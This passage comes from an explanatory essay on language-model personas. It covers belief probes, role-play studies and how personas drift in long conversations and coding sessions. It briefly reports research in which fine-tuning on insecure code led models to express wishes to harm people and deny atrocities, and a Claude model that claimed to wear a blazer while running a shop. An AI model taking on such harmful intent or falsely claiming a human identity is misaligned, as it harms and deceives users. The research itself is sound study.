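For the sceptic, b is about −6.9 and γ is about 3.9, the logarithm of 50. Without a discount, two lines give a probability of 0.71. With an illustrative δ of 0.5, it takes four lines to reach the same probability. The S shape comes from converting log-odds into probabilities. Raising the log-odds from −6.9 to −5.9 adds less than 0.002 to the probability, but raising them from −0.5 to 0.5 adds almost 0.25.

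The full equation has one more term, for steering. Adding a persona's vector to the activations shifted the whole curve left, so the model needed fewer examples, and subtracting it shifted the curve right. In the equation, steering has the same effect as changing the prior.

The fitted equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. For a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for a group of traits that models readily accept, such as an interest in science. The equation also fit a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but that model began to match a persona after only a few examples.

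These correlations are a weaker test of the equation than they seem, because the held-out data came from other steering strengths for the same personas, not from new personas. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than single answers, and it allows for only two possibilities, the persona and its opposite. Many processes in which small effects add up produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network calculates with priors and likelihoods. The study does show that examples in a prompt can shift a whole pattern of answers, gradually at first and then quickly, and that an assistant's usual answers don't prevent this.

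### Do the two observations have one source?

Askell's two observations from 2020 might have the same cause. As an argument:

1. To do a task from examples, a model has to infer from the context what sort of source its text comes from.
2. It infers who is speaking in the same way as it infers the task.
3. Therefore, a base model that is good at few-shot learning has no fixed speaker.

#### Does few-shot learning require inferring a source?

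In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model infers a hidden variable from the prompt, and that variable can include the author. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced gives less support to the idea that the model infers an author. It matches a new sentence with similar ones in the prompt and copies their label, and no part of it represents an author. An induction head can likewise put "Sarah" after "I'm" without representing what kind of person Sarah is.

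The argument is safer with a weaker premise, that the model's output depends on the patterns in its context. This is enough, because even a model that only copies names will write as Sarah after one prompt and as Bob after the other.

#### Are speakers inferred like tasks?

The best historical evidence that a prompt settles who is speaking comes from an early way of making assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues got helpful answers from a language model by using a few-shot prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. These examples defined a character in the same way that pairs of bad and good sentences define the task of grammar correction.

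Bigelow and colleagues applied their equation to a task without a persona, in which the model had to label financial news with the names for positive, neutral and negative swapped. The equation fitted almost as well as it did for personas, with a correlation of 0.96, although the model needed many more examples. Shanahan and colleagues also regard the ability to continue a pattern from a few examples as the basis of role play.

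Examples affect personas and tasks in similar ways, but similar curves can come from different parts of a network. A direct test would ablate the heads that few-shot tasks depend on and check whether the model also stops taking on personas from its prompt. Bigelow and colleagues didn't do this. Until somebody does, the premise is plausible, but only behavioural evidence supports it well.

#### Does the conclusion follow?

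This explanation also assumes that the training text has many different speakers. A model trained only on the works of one author, who wrote lists, sums, translations and puzzles of every kind, might learn to pick up tasks from a prompt but still do them all in the same voice. Xie and colleagues found something similar with tasks. Examples in the prompt did not help networks whose training documents all came from one concept.

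Few-shot learning needs training text that covers varied tasks, while a changeable speaker needs text by varied authors. GPT-3's training text had both kinds of variety because it came from the web. Askell's explanation mentioned only the variety of authors. Few-shot learning and the changeable speaker rely on the same use of context and the same training text, but a model that can learn from a few examples doesn't have to have the weakness of a changeable speaker.

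The argument also doesn't account for the contradictions in GPT-3's long texts. If each line is evidence about the speaker, a long text in one voice should make the speaker's identity more certain, and the last page should fit the first better than the second page does. Yet even a few sentences can contradict each other. A later version of GPT-3, which Andreas used for his examples, wrote that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. Andreas attributes such errors to the model's failure either to infer the author's state or to use it.

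Newer assistants still make mistakes like this. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its preliminary reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then retracted the answer. They guess that the model predicts an assistant who is knowledgeable but also says no to very simple questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and that it fails to combine these two traits. However, the idea that the model is playing a character is hard to refute if every contradiction counts as playing the character badly.

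### The default persona

All of this applies to a model that takes its speaker from the prompt. The main objection to applying it to current assistants is that their developers choose a speaker beforehand and train the model to be that speaker unless told otherwise.

Companies openly describe the character they want their assistants to have. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes a 2024 post in which Anthropic describes "character training", a part of post-training meant to give Claude traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic first used it for Claude 3. The company has also published a constitution for Claude, which Marks and colleagues, who work there, describe as partly an attempt to create a new example of what an AI can be like. Fiction offers few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory,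 so a developer who wants such a character has to describe it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* serves a similar purpose for the assistant in ChatGPT. These documents show what the companies intend, but they are little evidence of how well the character holds.

Marks and colleagues think a model learns to simulate many characters during its original training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model and say the idea isn't new, citing Andreas and Shanahan among others. In one version, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so a thoughtful answer makes thoughtful characters more probable and careless ones less so. Post-training could reduce the science sceptic's prior from 0.3 to 0.001 in this way. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, because post-training seems to do more than reweight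 existing characters.

Some odd results make sense if training examples are evidence about the character who would write them. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Nothing in the code was about harming people, but a programmer who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. This broader change didn't occur when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Those examples fitted a helpful assistant following instructions.

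A model can also take on traits of the human characters in its training text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also mention a Claude model that, while running a vending machine shop, offered to deliver to a customer by hand and said it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why a developer would have trained a model to claim this.

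#### A strong prior or a fixed speaker?

If the default persona is only a very probable character, enough text in another voice should displace it. Bigelow and colleagues' results fit this, since all the models they tested were assistants. But they measured only yes-or-no answers. A model can answer like a narcissist without changing its name or writing style, so a shift in these answers doesn't necessarily mean the whole persona has changed.

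The default also depends on the format of the input, because outside a conversation the model still predicts text by many different authors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally identify a user's message. The model continued with lines of technical data instead of a poem, as if the sentence came from a file in a programmer's notebook.

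Post-training weakens this predictor, though. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that assistants consistently predicted ordinary text worse than the base models they were made from. Further training on text prediction did not fully restore the ability. Training a model to prefer one speaker apparently makes it worse at predicting what other speakers would write.

Marks and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit neatly with the view that the Assistant is only one character among many. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful request. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to complete the user's sentence. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants it consistently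 favoured the outcome with the preferred task, whereas the base model was typically close to even. A real coin flip would not depend on Claude's preferences, so post-training had changed how the model predicts the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

*The Artificial Self* emphasizes a system's model of itself more than a choice among characters, and says that some identities are stable while others are too incoherent or vague to last. On that view, a default persona could be more than a high prior, because a model would also have evidence about what it is. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals that belong to no character. It also says that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like personas, and that the scale of post-training already grew substantially in 2025.

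## Belief: what it would take for a model to hold one

When a language model is prompted to write as Aristotle, it writes that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. In a new conversation with a student, the same model writes that the Earth orbits the Sun. Whether it believes either statement depends partly on what "believe" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

A stated belief is the answer a model gives when asked whether a claim is true. Beliefs also show in choices. A model that recommends leaving the umbrella at home treats rain as unlikely, even if it never says so. An internal representation of truth is a pattern in the activations that separates sentences the network treats as true from those it treats as false. An opinion the model voices for a character, such as Sarah's fondness for science, may not be the model's own.

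What a model states, what its activations represent as true, and what information it uses in other tasks can differ. A model playing Aristotle could state that the Sun circles the Earth while its activations represent the sentence as false, and it could still use modern astronomy when someone asks for the date of the next eclipse. Askell's remark that GPT-3 lacked a coherent "belief state" is based only on the text GPT-3 wrote.

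### The argument from Sarah and Bob

Her example suggests a stronger argument, which she didn't make herself:

1. A believer asserts the same thing across contexts.
2. What GPT-3 asserts depends on the prompt.
3. Therefore, GPT-3 has no beliefs.

Actors are a counterexample to the first premise. An actor can denounce science on stage every evening and work as a chemist during the day, and nobody concludes that she has no view of chemistry. The premise could be weakened to require only that a believer assert the same thing whenever she speaks sincerely. But then the argument works only if GPT-3's sincere assertions also vary with the prompt. A base model infers a speaker from every prompt, so it may never speak for itself as the actor does offstage. In that case its statements are poor evidence of what it believes, but it doesn't follow that it believes nothing.

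A liar who tells the police and his partner different stories about where the money is has to remember where it really is to lie well. His statements vary because he has a belief and uses it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) similarly points out that true beliefs would help both a model that tries to inform people and one that tries to deceive them, though the two would write very different things.

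skybrian's 2020 post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compares GPT-3 to a library and argues that it believes either nothing or everything, though this argument works best for an actual library. The post suggests that GPT-3 should be consistent where the web agrees, as it does on the words of "Jabberwocky". Where the web disagrees, the model might follow the style of the prompt and continue a flat-earth rant with a flat Earth, or it might choose at random. These were guesses, and one reader wanted tests before anyone took a strong view. Another objected that people also hold contradictory beliefs and deny the contradiction when someone points it out. The reply was that people often notice when something makes no sense and ask about it.

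GPT-3 has to choose the next word, which a library never does. It might use a signal that tracks which sentences are true to make that choice, but the Sarah and Bob prompts can't show whether it has one.

### What an internal belief would have to do

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them. Suppose someone names a probability x for rain and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who is 70 percent sure of rain earns the most on average by saying 70 percent. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change all of its activations, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network and propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and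 use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know, such as the capital of France. Otherwise, beliefs would not help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties. A representation of "true and easy to verify online" would pass the test but could still be useless for finding out what a model believes about string theory.

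Coherence means that the representation roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This isn't sufficient either, because for any sentence x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A signal for "true and widely believed" can therefore satisfy this rule just as well as a signal for "true".

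Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the benefit of researchers, who could do little with a different code for every subject. They also mention weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones could differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

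Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. That would be evidence that the model relies on the representation.

None of these criteria requires a model to say the same thing in every context. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, even within one conversation. But their coherence criterion suggests a test for personas. "The Earth orbits the Sun" means the same thing with or without "You are Aristotle" in front of it, so a belief-like representation should presumably give it about the same score either way.

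### Early truth probes and the word "not"

To look for such a representation, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that receives only the activations and not the text. The simplest kind computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the network's vector at the end of a sentence, and training sets the weights w and the number b. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods and found that both failed on negated sentences.

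Azaria and Mitchell had trained more complex probes on thousands of labelled statements, such as "Rome is the name of a country" (false), and tested them on subjects left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Accuracy was 69 to 97 percent, depending on the subject and the layer, and 81 to 83 percent for scientific facts. For negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. A probe that partly ignores the "not" would produce this result. Training the probes on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised this accuracy only to 53 to 60 percent.

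Burns and colleagues had avoided labels altogether. They trained a probe on pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and made this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term favours probabilities that add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. At the last layer, their average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so they were mostly detecting negation. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy above 80 percent on many datasets, but they used longer texts, such as film reviews, and mostly other types of model. The new result therefore shows that the method is fragile, not that the original numbers were wrong.

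Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions.

### Can a text predictor believe anything?

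Shanahan is cautious about saying that a language model "believes" anything. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he imagines Alice asking both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there or argue about it. The network inside the chatbot only models which words tend to follow others. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" probably comes next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is, and that an encyclopedia also contains the fact without believing it.

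He doesn't mind the word "belief" as casual shorthand, but he thinks a system has beliefs only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. He doesn't claim that a system built around a language model could never have beliefs, and he thinks the word becomes more appropriate as language models gain tools, images or a robot body.

Levinstein and Herrmann, replying to an earlier version of his argument, say he confused what a system is trained to do with how it does it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, a network might predict text better if it can tell true sentences from false ones. They don't claim that this has happened. Forming beliefs also brings no advantage in some situations, so they regard the question as largely empirical.

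This is a good answer to Shanahan's claim that the network's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth, since nobody can know whether they are without examining them. It is a weaker answer to his demand that a believer be able to check claims against the world. GPT-3 could not do this on its own, but an assistant that searches the web and corrects itself comes closer.

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), tried to show that a pure text predictor can have coherent degrees of belief. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every sentence states which of two objects comes first in an order of 200. The trained models were inconsistent even though each training text was consistent, and some violated more than 15 percent of the constraints that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c.

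They suspect that training on many texts works like a series of votes on individual sentences. Suppose one author ranks three objects a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Each author is consistent, but a majority puts a before b, b before c, and c before a, which no single ranking can satisfy. If this is right, the mixture of authors that Askell blamed for GPT-3's changing opinions could also produce contradictions in a model that isn't imitating anyone in particular.

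The models then wrote texts expressing their provisional beliefs and trained on those texts, which made the beliefs more coherent. When Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted the models' beliefs, the models came to accept it and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without the self-training, they accepted the new statement but became badly inconsistent. Even the self-trained models were "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Still, this example shows that predicting text doesn't rule out coherent beliefs. It is weak evidence about GPT-3, whose training included no such stage, and it covers only beliefs about the order of 200 objects, which is a very simple domain.

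Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. They think that if ChatGPT understands and answers questions, it also has beliefs and desires.

They also argue against two objections. A text predictor can be other things too, just as Michael Jordan was more than a basketball player, so critics who call language models "just autocomplete" haven't shown that the models lack minds. Mistakes don't show this either, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have beliefs.

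The comparison with children doesn't help much with Sarah and Bob. A child who talks nonsense is still one child, whereas GPT-3 is continuing the text well when it writes as Bob, not making a mistake. If we start from ordinary observation, we see that Sarah likes science and that Bob thinks it is nonsense. That may be a reason to attribute beliefs to the characters, but we still don't know which belief, if either, is the model's.

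### Asking the same question in other words

Rewording a question is the mildest test of consistency across contexts because it doesn't change who is speaking. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns covering 38 types of fact, with several wordings for each type. They tested models from BERT's generation and found that rewording often changed the answer. Consistency was poor overall but varied a lot between types of fact.

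Newer models were more consistent, even on questions about values. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked large open models and GPT-4o about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and four languages (English, Chinese, German and Japanese). The models were relatively consistent across all four, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

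Base models answered reworded questions more consistently than fine-tuned ones. This is compatible with Askell, because a model can answer paraphrases consistently and still change its opinion when a prompt introduces a new speaker, such as Sarah or Bob. Consistent answers also don't prove belief, since a good search engine would find the same encyclopedia article for several wordings.

### When the persona changes

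Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model's internal truth signal changes when it takes on a persona. They used two post-trained assistants, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and 15 personas: ten historical figures and five typical people of a certain era.

For each persona, the team prepared 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since all 240 are false, a signal that tracks only truth should not differ between the two groups. The team measured the signal with a linear probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

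When a system prompt described the persona, Llama answered every question about its name, birthplace and the like in character, but the truth signal changed much less. The same was true when the prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, and after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. False claims that the person would have believed did move towards "true" relative to other false claims, and with the system prompt or fine-tuning this happened for all 15 personas. But the shift was small, and fine-tuning raised the average score of these claims on Llama by only 0.05 compared with the original model.

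The team also tested how firmly the models held these claims. They put a claim into the model's previous answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The fine-tuned Llama stood by the persona's false beliefs 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the person would also have accepted. It often retracted the false claim while staying in character.

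More intensive training had larger effects. In Open Character Training, the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, and then trains on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The team also studied emergent misalignment, the kind of broad change that training on insecure code can cause, here mostly using harmful medical advice instead. These are the results for Llama:

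| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Its rise in truth score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the two percentages cover a wider range of false claims. Open Character Training also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Training can therefore change what a model represents as true, although a persona in the prompt mostly changes what it says.

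For these two assistants, the results favour the comparison with an actor over the one with a library, but how strongly depends on whether the probe measures truth. On Llama, the false claims that the personas would have believed averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before it, well above the average false statement. Perhaps the probe partly measures how plausible a sentence sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

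The evidence that the models use this signal is also modest. The fine-tuned personas defended about 7 percent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below the average, and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21. A better test of Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion would be to change the signal directly and check whether the model then defends different claims.

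GPT-3 might not have given the same results, because as a base model it had no default persona to return to. Bob's opinion is also harder to test than Darwin's aether, because researchers can train a truth probe only on claims whose truth is settled, and "science is all nonsense" is partly a value judgement. A probe might show that a model writing as Bob still represents the Earth as orbiting the Sun, but not whether the model has its own attitude to science.

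## How personas drift over long conversations

During a conversation, a model may gradually stop behaving like the character it started as, even if nobody changes the prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes persona drift as the progressive divergence of a model's behaviour from its assigned role. The term also covers departures from an assistant's default persona.

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to be Marta, a strict and formal Latin tutor. If Marta has become chummy after sixty messages and praises every wrong answer, her persona has drifted. If she is still strict but mentions her two brothers in one message and says she is an only child in the next, she has contradicted herself, but her persona hasn't drifted. Forgetting that the student's exam is on Friday isn't drift either, and may happen because that message no longer fits into the context window. If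 her tone softens because the student asked her to be less strict, the model is following a request. Someone who reads only the late messages can't tell a requested change from drift.

Forgetting facts and losing a persona can overlap. A tutor who forgets that her name is Marta has lost both a fact and part of her persona. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) separates memory, which keeps a speaker from contradicting earlier statements, from identity, meaning a speaker's style and patterns of response, and covers only identity.

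### Ways of measuring drift

Asking a model the same question early and late in a conversation can reveal drift, but the first question and its answer stay in the context and may affect later replies. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the conversation at a chosen point, asking the question only in the copy, and then discarding the copy.

Researchers then have to compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use an embedding model, a separate network that converts a text into a vector, and compute

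drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ the answer after turn t, and E the embedding. The result is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, and it grows as the answers become less alike. This is cheap, but it counts any change in content as drift. Luo and Laban's questions are about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations, and a worried client who has received good advice ought to answer them differently at the end. The distance can also be too small. "I trust doctors" and "I don't trust doctors" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may place them close together.

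A judge model, another language model that scores each answer, can in principle handle both cases. But its scores depend on which model is used as the judge and on how its instructions define staying in character. Psychological questionnaires give easily compared numbers, but they record only the model's self-description, so Marta could go on describing herself as strict while accepting every wrong answer.

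### Taking on the partner's identity

In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied a failure in which a chatbot speaks as if it were the person it is talking to. They used BlenderBot, a Facebook model they had fine-tuned on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. The model received its character's name and description, its partner's name and a description of the place. In one example, it played a guest who meets a thief, and it said, "I am your thief!"

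Human partners held 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked its mistakes. The basic version mistook its identity in 6.45 percent of its replies and in 35.1 percent of conversations. People playing the same game did so in 1.34 percent of replies and about 5 percent of conversations.

BlenderBot's context window held only 128 tokens, so the description of its character soon dropped out. But keeping the description in context did not stop the model from mistaking its identity. A version with a window of 1,024 tokens, enough for the description and the whole conversation, did no better. It made this mistake in 7.35 percent of replies and 38.4 percent of conversations.

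It's less clear that these mistakes are drift. Conversations in the game's dataset have about 13 lines, or 6.5 per speaker. If the test conversations were about as long, and every reply had the same independent chance of a mistake, the share of conversations with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0645)^6.5 ≈ 0.35

which is almost exactly what Shuster and colleagues found. If a model that had once taken on its partner's identity usually kept it, the mistakes would cluster in fewer conversations. They look more like separate slips, after which the model returned to its character.

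The team also trained a classifier to guess which character had spoken a line. After the first couple of turns, it became much less accurate on lines from the version with the short window. However, lines written by people also became gradually harder to attribute as their conversations went on, so a model losing its persona does not explain all of the decline.

The best remedy had the network attend to the character description a second time and the classifier pick the most fitting of several candidate replies. Mistakes fell to 2.23 percent of replies and 14.7 percent of conversations. Training the model to identify the speaker worked less well. It learned to name the right character 87 percent of the time, but it mistook its identity in 10 percent of its replies, more often than before. The network could evidently represent who was speaking without using that information when it wrote.

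Newer models can still gradually adopt the language and views of the model they are talking to. Luo and Laban describe this "echoing" in simulated conversations between a client and an adviser. Their human reviewers found no echoing when each model received a transcript that marked every earlier message as its own or the other model's.

### Nine models and 36 personal questions

Choi and colleagues had two copies of a model talk about 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, taken from a psychology experiment on how people become close. They ran 20 of these conversations with each of nine models, at first without giving them a persona. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the models filled in 14 questionnaires, with 40 scales in total, about personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The team counted a scale as stable if its scores showed no statistically significant change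 between the three points.

| Family | Smallest model | Next size | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Mixtral (8x7B and 8x22B) | 27 | – | 19 |
| Qwen 2 (7 and 72 billion) | 20 | – | 16 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 7 scales stable and GPT-4o kept 5, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model. Choi and colleagues concluded that larger models drift more and that size matters more than model family. The first conclusion fits the table, except that LLaMA did not get worse between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The second is doubtful because LLaMA 70B and Qwen 72B are about the same size but differ by 10 stable scales, while the two sizes of Qwen differ by only 4.

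The small models were also stable partly because they often didn't join in, replying instead that they were an AI and explaining the theme in general terms. The larger ones invented memories and feelings, which then became part of the context for later answers. Because these models had no assigned persona, they may have been working out the details of a character who was undecided at the start, as a chatbot does with the object in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. That is a change of identity as the questionnaires measure it, but it's hard to call it a departure from a persona.

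The team then gave personas to GPT-4o and LLaMA 405B. Some were outgoing and goal-oriented, and others were emotionally sensitive and so more open to a partner's influence. GPT-4o kept 2 scales stable with the first kind and 6 with the second, compared with 5 without a persona. LLaMA kept 16 and 10 stable, compared with 7 without a persona. The personas therefore seemed to help LLaMA and hardly helped GPT-4o, but these tests used only 10 conversations for each kind of persona. A real change is less likely to be statistically significant in a smaller sample, which may explain some of LLaMA's extra stable scales.

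### Long coding sessions

Coding assistants can work for hours on one task, reading files, running programs and responding to the results. Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly software work with some writing. For their main comparison, they chose one session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 assistant steps. They tested 23 models from ten organisations on this session, 22 of the models at 12 different points.

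At each point, a model received text from the session and then an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In the control condition, meaningless filler of the same length and structure replaced the session. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 to 3. A model that politely explained that it had no personal preferences got a 3. One that simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" got a 0. The measure of drift was

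gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

On five questions related to coding, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. It varied widely even between models from the same developer:

| Model | Developer | After filler | After real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
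| Nemotron Super 120B | NVIDIA | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | NVIDIA | 2.63 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Command A | Cohere | 2.82 | 2.35 | 0.47 |
| Command R7B | Cohere | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Opus 4.1 looks very stable because it already talked freely about its preferences after filler, where it scored only 0.88, so the real session had little left to change. In another test, which asked for a single command with no introduction, it broke the format 17.5 percentage points more often after real sessions than after filler, and its typical answer in the main session was almost eight times as long.

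The scoring also assumes that a proper assistant has no preferences. Anthropic trains Claude to have traits such as curiosity, so a Claude model that names a favourite language isn't obviously departing from the character its developer intended. Ding and colleagues claim that the models' way of answering changed, not that an underlying self did. Questions like "Who are you?" produced an average gap of just 0.09 among six models that drifted on other questions. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models.

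#### An early change

The change usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Haiku 4.5 went from 0.24 to 0.64 between the first step and the fifth. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. When the team tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then shrank slightly.

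Shuffled sessions and other people's sessions had about the same effect, so the models weren't reacting to the history of one particular collaboration. In the main comparison, all 23 models read a transcript written by Claude, with the assistant's lines presented as their own. Some of what looks like drift could therefore be imitation of Claude's style. Ding and colleagues haven't tested whether the models change as much in their own sessions.

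The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges. Some judges therefore rated the model as more assistant-like after real work than after filler. The judges agreed more about which models drift more, and all of them found larger gaps for Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models haven't become uniformly more stable.

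#### Summaries and reminders

When a session outgrows the context window, a coding tool can replace the earlier part with a summary, which is known as compaction. Across 169 compactions, this did not fully reset the persona, even though the summary removes most of the text that could have changed it. The gap fell by an average of 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019, whereas a full reset would have lowered it by about 0.165. A partial reset is still possible, because a fall of 0.074 would be nearly half of the gap.

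A short reminder had a much larger effect. Ding and colleagues inserted an "anchor" of about 78 tokens. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included one example answer consisting only of a command. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges with the same structure on unrelated topics, such as converting units, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any orderly interruption helps somewhat. Repeating the instructions before and after the session worked just as well, with a score of 2.99.

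The anchor is a less impressive repair than it seems. It describes the model as having no preferences, and several of the test questions are about its preferences. It can also make a model much more reserved than it was without any coding session, instead of restoring its original persona. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler, but with the anchor it scored 3 on all five questions, even 20 exchanges later. The anchor also made models better at following strict output formats, but no better than the exchange about unit conversion did.

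### Where models end up when they talk to each other

A persona that changes might keep changing indefinitely or settle into a stable state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for a proposal and the other against it. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models. Ko and Geiping converted the responses into vectors, subtracted the average for each topic, and compared where the debates ended.

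Copies of the same model started from similar responses but moved towards an area typical of that model. This happened in repeated runs, and with neutral roles as well as opposing ones. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractors, after the states that a physical system settles into from many starting points. They also cite a more dramatic case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In about 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words.

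When two different models talked, they usually ended up closer together than their separate attractors. Ko and Geiping measured this as

contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' final responses / distance between their final responses when each talks to its own copy)

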